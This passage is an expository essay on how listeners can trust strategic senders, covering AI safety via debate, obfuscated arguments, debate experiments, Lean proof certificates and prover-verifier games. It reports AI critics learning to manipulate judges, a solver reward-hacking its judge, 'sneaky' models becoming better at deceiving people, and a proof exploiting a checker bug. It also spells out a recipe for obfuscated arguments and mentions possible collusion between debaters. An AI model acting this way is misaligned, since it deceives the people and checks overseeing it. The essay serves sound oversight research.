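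*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) makes agreement practical by replacing Bayesian reasoning with *conversation calibration*. For example, a doctor and an AI model discuss a new patient each day and later learn the outcome. The model's predictions have to be right on average for each combination of its current prediction and the doctor's last one, and the doctor's predictions have to meet the same condition in reverse. Over enough days, they then agree quickly on all but a fraction δ of them.

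| What the two exchange | Most rounds needed | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Estimates of d quantities | d/(ε²δ) | 10,000 for d = 10 |
| Only the action each recommends | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

In the last row, ε measures how much worse each party thinks the other's recommended action could be. All three figures are upper limits, and the final predictions or actions are better than those either party started with.

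Two honest parties can agree and still miss what they could have learned together. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate fair coin toss and estimate the chance that the results differ. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. The paper proves that such conversations make good use of the combined information in some settings. The main condition is that whenever the combined information beats a constant guess, at least one party's own information does too.

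A strategic sender has no reason to provide the missing information. The prosecutor can say "50%", hear the judge say "50%", and end the conversation in agreement while knowing that the defendant is innocent. A listener can keep their own estimates calibrated whoever they talk to, so the persuasion bound still holds over many claims that are later settled. But the conversation is guaranteed to make them better informed only if the other party is calibrated too, and a sender that reports its estimates selectively can meet that condition while revealing very little.

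## Can a rival speaker make up for what the listener cannot compute?

A listener who can't work out what a sender has omitted could hear it from someone who wants them to know. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and the economist John Roberts studied a listener who hears from several senders, none of whom can lie. They found that if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener can decide correctly without the extreme scepticism that unraveling requires. Whenever the listener is about to decide wrongly, at least one sender prefers the right decision and can prove the missing fact.

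The claim with a prior of 0.5 has ten clues, three of them favourable. If one sender shows those three, a listener who takes them at face value gives the claim a probability of 0.77. If a rival then shows the other seven, the same listener's probability falls to 0.16, which is correct given all ten clues.

A rival can also spare the listener a hard calculation. When the lawyer in the courtroom example shows facts 2 and 3, a judge working alone must solve the lawyer's problem in every scenario to correct the probability of innocence from 67% to 33%. If a prosecutor proves that fact 1 is false, two guilty scenarios and one innocent one remain, and the judge can get to 33% by counting them.

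The rival needs a reason to speak and a way to find the missing fact. Two sellers of sugary drinks have no reason to reveal a fact about sugar. An investor betting against a bank has a reason to expose a booby trap in its loan pools, but faces the same infeasible search as the buyers. A competitor could publish the prime factors of the manufacturer's 617-digit number, which anyone could check by multiplying, but only if it knew them.

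### Debate between two AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge, who is the listener. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether it is.

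A debate can be short even if the full case is enormous, because each reply narrows the dispute. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly says that 15 are below 50, she must claim that 11 are above it, where there are only 10. Bob then picks the upper half, and Alice divides that. After at most seven divisions they disagree about a single number, such as 91 (which is 7 × 13), and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a dispute about the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, about 100 divisions are enough.

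The same method works for Bayes' rule. In the example with 300 suppliers, the auditor has to count the combinations of payments that are consistent with a thousand statements. Alice can state the total and split it by whether the firm paid the first supplier. Bob picks the part she has miscounted, and they repeat the process with the second supplier. After 300 rounds they disagree about a single combination, which the auditor can check against the statements. An auditor who could never have computed the posterior now has the exact figure, so the persuasion bound applies again.

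A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in P. If one debater supplies solutions to check, the judge can also answer those in NP. Irving and colleagues show that with two debaters and polynomially many turns, the judge can answer every question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, coNP and the counting problems involved in Bayes' rule.

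The judge doesn't even have to read much. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation built from simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs, which come to about 33 bits for a calculation with a billion steps.

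These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can pick the half where Alice has miscounted only if he knows the right count.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people debated physics problems under rules like these. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves. The researchers found ways to stop several tricks. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, so they let the opponent question one of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

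They found no way to stop what they call *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither can tell which. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime with quick tests that don't find any factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows how to compute. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides each range again.

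Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest proof is fairly obviously easier to check. They had more trouble with the physics problems, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones for every question they studied. To build one, you find a supporting claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. You argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer, then defend each of these statements the same way.

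The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. A speaker defending a false statement F chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. Defending each with two more statements gives four, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. A judge who treated the possible errors as independent would think there was a 37% chance that all 1,024 were true, even though one is certain to be false.

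Honest arguments were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano published two partial ones, each with about 30 steps in less than half of the full argument. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on such steps, which they consider unreasonable. They describe individual debates and give no win rates, so it is hard to say how often the tactic works.

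They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*. In MA, named for Merlin and Arthur, Merlin supplies a written proof and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, with random numbers if he needs them. MA is like NP with a small allowance for error, and most complexity theorists think the two are equal. On this analysis, a rival with this limit adds little to what the listener could learn from one sender who writes out a complete proof.

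### When every claim is true

A sender who makes an obfuscated argument has asserted at least one falsehood, so it isn't strictly truthful, even if it doesn't know which statement is false. The bank with the booby trap never says anything false. In both cases, the listener is safe only if someone can find something small, a false statement or the booby trap, in a very large search space.

Barnes and Christiano also came across the truthful version, which they call *misleading implications*. The dishonest debater makes a series of correct claims that together suggest a wrong answer. Under the original rules, the honest debater had to dispute one of the claims, even though all were correct. The fix was to include in every round the question of which answer the claims best support, so that the honest debater could choose to argue about that.

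This is enough if the honest debater knows what is missing, as with the seven unfavourable clues. It helps much less against the bank, because the rival can't find the booby trap either.

### Ways to limit obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes one solution. It treats a human judgement as a question that anyone can ask in a single step. The sender, Alice, writes out every step of her work, including the answers she expects a human to give. Her rival, Bob, points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater does little more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

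*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted New York laws. He hid a few phrases in them that gave him great power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed to those phrases, so the legislators would have had to read only a few lines.

The disadvantage is length. An AI system might solve a problem in a million steps using shortcuts that no human can follow. A version with human-sized steps might take the square of that number, a trillion, and be too long to write. The debaters could write out the short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes, but then obfuscation is possible again, because Bob may not know which of Alice's shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

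In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob can say how doubtful he is without saying where the error is. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability. To earn a reward, Alice must pick one of Bob's estimates and say correctly whether it is too high or too low. The debate then continues on that subclaim.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's doubt resembles the discount that a wary buyer applies to a bank's loan pools, but Alice, unlike an honest bank, has a way to overcome it if she is honest.

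In general, Alice must be unable to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, which is nearly the same requirement as Dwork and colleagues' outcome indistinguishability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob with not much more computing power than Alice can meet it, but the computation he needs grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to build such a Bob, because its construction uses the true answers, so the hope is that training will produce one.

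An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of ten, because each can be wrong just 10% of the time while the conclusion is always wrong. If ρ is large, Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting every part of it slightly. False claims lose on average whether or not the argument is stable, so the mistakes are on the side of caution. (An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since joined the paper found and fixed the error.)

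### How many checks does an argument need?

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler method with a stronger guarantee, which holds for every question and not just on average. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or he can choose a subclaim at random for the next round.

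For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance of finding an error, or just over a quarter. If he checks ten, the chance that he misses every error is less than 6%. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob has to check all 50 to be sure.

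The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least one. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is ρ, which equals Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stability number. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to the weights that give this minimum, he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each has a weight of 1/17 and ρ is just under 4, while with 50 papers each has a weight of one and ρ is 50.

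If each subclaim rests on further subclaims for d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose there are five levels, and at each one Alice claims a two-thirds majority of 99 items. There are 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, items at the bottom. With ρ = 4, ρᵈ is 1,024, so about 2,400 runs are enough to catch a false claim 90% of the time, and each run uses one human judgement. If every majority were 50 to 49, ρᵈ would be over 300 million.

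Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better. In the example with five levels and a ρ of 4, being right 90% of the time takes at least about 820 judgements, including those Bob makes himself by predicting what a human would say. The result holds even if Bob is honest and the whole argument is visible, but it depends on treating human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that the only way to learn a verdict is to ask for it. Methods that use the internal workings of a computation can sometimes verify it with far less work, but nobody has a description of human judgement that such methods could use.

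This method doesn't require Bob to know anything about the subject. He calculates the weights and picks at random, like the auditor who can't read 3,000 pages and studies 30 of them. A listener with a computer could do this without a rival. So when nobody can find the flaws in an argument, a rival helps the listener about as much as a well-designed random audit would.

Fragile arguments are also hard to check without a rival. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and they construct methods that use only one system. Their main result requires the final answer to stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong. The verifier can then check a few judgements and use cryptographic methods to check the rest of the work. The paper cites a proof that no such method can work for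 every computation, because some answers depend on every judgement being right.

### Do debates help real judges?

The newest experiment with people offers tentative evidence that a rival speaker can make up for what the listener cannot compute. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific topics. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Some participants followed a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short speeches. Others heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer and took questions.

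| Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but judges choosing between two answers were still wrong 42% of the time. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, the most confident 28% did better and were wrong a quarter of the time. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

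Weaker AI models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing truthful persuasion. Their AI debaters argued about who was guilty in detective stories and had to keep to the facts. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, repeat an early impression or include fallacies. Among 369 people, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

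The rival in this experiment had little chance to help, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged. A real opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical long-winded speech may be less persuasive. Still, style swayed the judges even though they heard both sides.

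In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate for training, its original purpose. A model learned to solve mathematics problems by trying to convince a weaker model, the judge, that its answers were right. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training on the correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

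The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. In a post of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded a verdict against the solver. They acknowledge that a word limit may keep a critic from explaining a real but subtle flaw.

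Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. They paired strong and weak models on programming and logic puzzles, and asked the weak model to judge the strong one's solutions. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic. Adding rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference. With only five pairings, the pattern could have other explanations.

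Elasky and colleagues also note that earlier experiments found clearer benefits when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. That fits Milgrom and Roberts's theory, since a rival who can reveal a hidden fact solves the listener's problem directly.

In Irving and colleagues' first experiment in 2018, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, and they couldn't falsify any. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, even though one debater always chose pixels to mislead it.

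### Advisers who are not direct opponents

Debate gives the two sides opposite goals, so each gains by exposing the other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the debaters don't try to win, and that two misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge. In ordinary life, too, competing advisers often want some of the same things.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a listener who consults several AI advisers, none of which shares the listener's goals. Its main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to the listener's own. Suppose a patient cares equally about living longer and being comfortable, while one adviser cares only about length of life and another only about comfort. The patient can't trust either adviser alone, but the average of their goals matches the patient's exactly.

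If the patient were about to choose badly, the right choice would raise this average, so at least one adviser would benefit from it and have a reason to provide the missing information. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the listener does about as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, provided such an adviser could have taught them the best choice. A version of the result covers listeners who don't reason strategically but tend to pick options that look better.

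Adding advisers makes the condition easier to meet if their goals differ, but not if they share the same bias. If every adviser earns a commission on the same medicine, every average of their goals favours selling it. Advisers with directly opposed goals can also fail to meet the condition. If a prosecutor always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, no average of their goals depends on whether the defendant is guilty. The judge then has to rely on Milgrom and Roberts's argument, which requires the lawyers to have proof of the facts that matter.

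## How much do statements that are cheap to check restore?

A listener who can check a sender's proof alone doesn't need a rival speaker or a theory of the sender's motives. For example, the manufacturer that encodes a safety result in a 617-digit number could also publish the number's two prime factors. Anyone with a computer could then quickly multiply them, confirm that they are prime and read off the result. The factors are a *certificate*, extra material that lets a listener with limited computing power quickly check a claim, even one they could never have worked out themselves.

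If no false claim has a certificate, a listener who becomes certain of a claim only after checking its certificate never becomes certain of a false one. The persuasion bound agrees, since its ceiling for false claims is zero when q is 1. But this listener doesn't need a correct prior, knowledge of the sender's habits or the ability to compute a posterior.

### Claims with no known short proof

A sender can often prove that something exists by showing it. Some claims that a thing does *not* exist also have short proofs. Suppose a hospital says that no rota can give each of its 20 nurses a different one of 20 shifts that she is able to work. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign the shifts, but the hospital can prove its claim by naming four nurses who can work only the same three shifts. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that whenever no such rota exists, there is always some group of nurses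 who can work fewer shifts between them than there are nurses in the group.

Many other claims that something is absent have no known certificate of this kind. Someone who finds a booby trap in a bank's loan pools can prove it by listing the overloaded pools and the classes of loans in them, but an honest bank has no known comparable way to prove that its pools contain no booby trap unless it used one of the provably safe graphs. Most complexity theorists think this is unavoidable in the worst case, because otherwise NP would equal coNP, but nobody has proved that the two differ.

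### What a proof checker checks

Certificates are most developed in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer nearly always does the checking. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, the most popular program for this, as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result.

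An author writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A program called the *kernel* then checks that the proof follows from the definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks beside the theorem | Catches mistakes and gaps in this proof |
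| A list of the axioms used | Catches gaps in earlier results, and extra assumptions |
| Replaying the stored proofs | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparison with a trusted statement, using several kernels | Catches deliberate cheating |

The manual recommends the strictest check for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. The listener, or someone they trust, states the theorem in a separate file, and the sender supplies only the proof. The listener then has to understand the theorem but needn't read the proof, however long it is.

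Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) reported that the proofs took him a few weeks for each of four papers. He estimated that two other papers would take a few months each, because the existing libraries lacked the background results.

AI systems now do this work on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

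A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. This fits the hope that Lean checking keeps errors out, but it's weak evidence, since a single error would have been in the unchecked manuscripts more than half the time by chance.

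Checking a proof is easy compared with finding one, but it can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. Anthropic asked the mathematician who wrote the post on Xena to look at it. His own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A listener who really distrusted the sender would want to run the check on a machine that didn't belong to the sender.

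The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also got past an old version of an independent kernel because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

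A second kernel helps, since a false proof must then exploit bugs in both. But a sender that is good at finding bugs tests a checker much harder than honest mathematicians do. An imperfect checker still provides strong evidence. If a sender can get certificates for half of its true claims and for one in a thousand of its false ones, a certificate multiplies the odds by 500, which would raise a claim's probability from 10% to 98%.

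### What people still have to judge

Lean can verify that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone meant to prove. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to claim that at least half of the first n numbers have some property, and writes "at least 1/2 × n" using Lean's natural numbers. Division there drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0, and the statement means only that the count is at least zero. Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

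An expert can spot such slips in a short statement, but some statements depend on many definitions. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. The post on Xena says that its author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions, and that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against errors that would make the statement false, but an error could still have made the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem.

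A reader may also misjudge which result the certificate covers. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have concluded that the code verified the proof of the conjecture.

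The formal proof may also follow a different route from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the certificate is no evidence that the written argument works. The paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't measure how often translations go wrong in practice.

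Once someone has checked the statement, little of this matters to a listener who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He argues that mathematicians gain understanding by trying to refute a claim themselves and seeing why it holds up, and that a certificate lets them skip this work.

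Bernstein sees an advantage here, because referees who needn't look for errors can concentrate on whether a paper is interesting and new. No certificate exists for either quality. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI called its release "the beginning, not the completion". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but expect lasting damage if people do it badly.

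### Choosing among certified truths

A sender can still choose which proved statements to show. The sender in Demski's trolling theorem could attach a Lean proof to every announcement and do just as much harm to a listener who updates on the announcement alone. Similarly, a reader can't tell how good a model is from a list of 372 problems on which it made progress without also knowing how many problems it tried. OpenAI did publish statistics on this, but no Lean proof can certify them. The listener needs a certificate for Milgrom's statement "I have reported everything I know".

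*Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar 2026) studies the problem for banks' stress tests. If a regulator publishes everything it knows about weak banks, depositors may panic and withdraw their money at once, but publishing nothing leaves those banks under no pressure to improve. As with the prosecutor's investigation, the best policy may be partly random.

Suppose there are 80 sound banks and 20 weak ones, and the rule passes every sound bank and a random half of the weak ones. Then 90 banks pass, and depositors can be 89% confident that any one of them is sound. The regulator attaches to each result a certificate proving that the rule produced it.

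But the regulator sees the results first, so it can withhold the ten fails. If depositors know that every bank took the test, they can infer that any bank without a published result failed. If another 100 banks, with the same mix of sound and weak, didn't take the test this year, the ten that failed are hidden among 110 banks without published results. Depositors will then think each of those banks is 73% likely to be sound, even if they understand exactly what the regulator is doing.

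The problem is worse if the regulator can rerun the rule after a fail and publish only the pass. Every bank then eventually passes with a valid certificate, so a pass gives no information about the bank, but depositors who think they are seeing the first result still have 89% confidence in it.

### Hiding the result from the sender

Azar's solution hides the result from the sender, who still knows the facts about the bank. The listener receives the result with a certificate. The sender can refuse to take part, but the refusal is public and must come before the draw, so the sender can refuse because the bank is weak but not because the result was bad.

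Azar proves that anyone who can build such a system can also build *secure two-party computation*, and vice versa. Secure two-party computation lets two people calculate something from their private information while each learns only the agreed output. Two millionaires could use it to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth.

The proof uses a simpler tool called *random oblivious transfer*. The sender gets two random strings of bits, and the listener gets one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The sender doesn't learn which string the listener has, and the listener learns nothing about the other one. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that oblivious transfer is enough to build any secure two-party computation.

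One direction of the proof treats the two strings as the facts about the world. The disclosure rule selects one string at random, with equal probability, and shows it to the listener along with its number. The sender knows both strings but, under Azar's privacy condition, can't tell which one the listener saw. This is random oblivious transfer, so a system for private certified persuasion is enough to build secure computation.

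The other direction takes three steps.

1. *Let the listener choose.* The sender now has two messages, 0 and 1, and the listener wants one of them without revealing which. The two random strings serve as locks, and the listener can open only one. A listener who can open lock 1 but wants message 0 asks the sender to swap the messages before locking them. A listener who can open lock 0 asks for no swap. Since the coin toss decided which lock the listener can open, the request gives away nothing about the message they want.
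2. *Replace a trusted person.* By the results from the 1980s, two parties who can do this can imitate any trusted go-between whose task is an efficient computation.
3. *Describe the go-between that persuasion needs.* It draws the facts and shows them to the sender, asks whether to continue, then applies the rule and gives the result only to the listener. All of this is efficient if the rule is, so the two parties can do without the go-between.

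The sender's computational limits help the listener here, because the system works only if the sender can't break the encryption. Known versions assume that a particular problem is hard, such as factoring or certain lattice problems. A sender that could solve that problem could see the results and again suppress the bad ones.

The system also leaves the sender considerable freedom. It lets the prosecutor prove that he followed the investigation he chose, but the judge still convicts as many innocent defendants. It doesn't show that the facts fed into the rule are true, and Azar leaves that check to auditors and supervisors. Hiding a random draw doesn't help against a sender who, like the defence lawyer, picks from facts they already know.

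### Training AI systems to write for weaker readers

Most answers from AI systems have no formal version, so researchers have tried training models to write explanations that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answer to school-level mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

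They then trained models to play a game. A "helpful" model wrote correct solutions, a "sneaky" one wrote wrong solutions that looked right, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell them apart. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful model's solutions.

Training for clearer explanations improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a shortfall now known as the *legibility tax*. People also got worse at catching the sneaky model's errors, so the training had made that model better at deceiving them.

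*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid losing accuracy to clarity by having one model solve the problem as well as it can and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. Kenton and colleagues' debate training is a related approach. It also lost a little accuracy, though more because of the judge's mistakes than because of any effect of writing clearly.

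The verifier in these games is a trained model, and a capable enough sender may find ways to fool it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) replaces the trained verifier with a fixed mathematical test. In the main experiment, a small model finds the largest number that divides two others and proves its answer. For 91 and 35, the answer is 7. The proof is that 7 divides both and that 7 = 2 × 91 − 5 × 35, so any number that divides both must also divide 7. A wrong answer has no valid proof, however much the model is trained. This method works only for questions that have such a test.

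### Would shorter messages help?

A blunter remedy is to limit how much the sender may say. A short message has less room for confusing detail, and the AI that argued with people about politics was less persuasive when the researchers limited and slowed its replies. But a length limit also gives the sender an excuse to leave things out.

The earlier claim has a prior of 0.5 and ten clues. If the limit is three clues, the sender shows three favourable ones, or fewer if there aren't three. The table gives the share of claims that a listener who reasons perfectly would judge correctly.

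| What the listener sees | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| All ten clues | 73% |
| Three clues that the listener picks at random | 65% |
| Up to three favourable clues that the sender picks | 58% |

The limit protects a naive listener, who can't get above 0.77 with three clues but passes 0.9 with six. For everyone else it removes information, and most of what remains depends on who chooses the clues. A listener who can insist on a random selection loses about half as much information as one who lets the sender choose.

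For formal proofs, it makes more sense to limit the length of the statement and its definitions than the length of the proof. A proof can run to 13 million lines because a machine checks it, but a person has to understand every definition the statement relies on.

### Where certificates run out

In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman recalls Descartes' point that our knowledge of the world comes through the senses, which an elaborate deception could fool. Mathematicians can demand complete certainty because their subject is abstract. When a theorem is about something physical, part of the claim has no certificate. Bernstein mentions a formal proof that some encryption software computes the right function. The proof depends on a definition of the software's machine language, so if a chip departs from that definition, the proof doesn't cover what the chip does.

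More of a claim about causes is left uncertified. Suppose a company says its drug saves lives. A certificate can show that the published survival rates follow from the trial data, and a digital signature can show that nobody has altered the data since the hospital signed it. Neither can show that doctors assigned patients at random, that the patients who dropped out were like those who stayed, or that the company didn't run four other trials without reporting them. Public trial registers help expose unreported trials, but only if companies have to register each trial before it starts.

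Whether the extra months of life are worth the side effects depends on what the patient cares about, so no proof can settle it. The company can certify the survival rates and say little about the nausea. The patient could then check every number the company gives and still choose a treatment they would have refused if they had heard more about the nausea.
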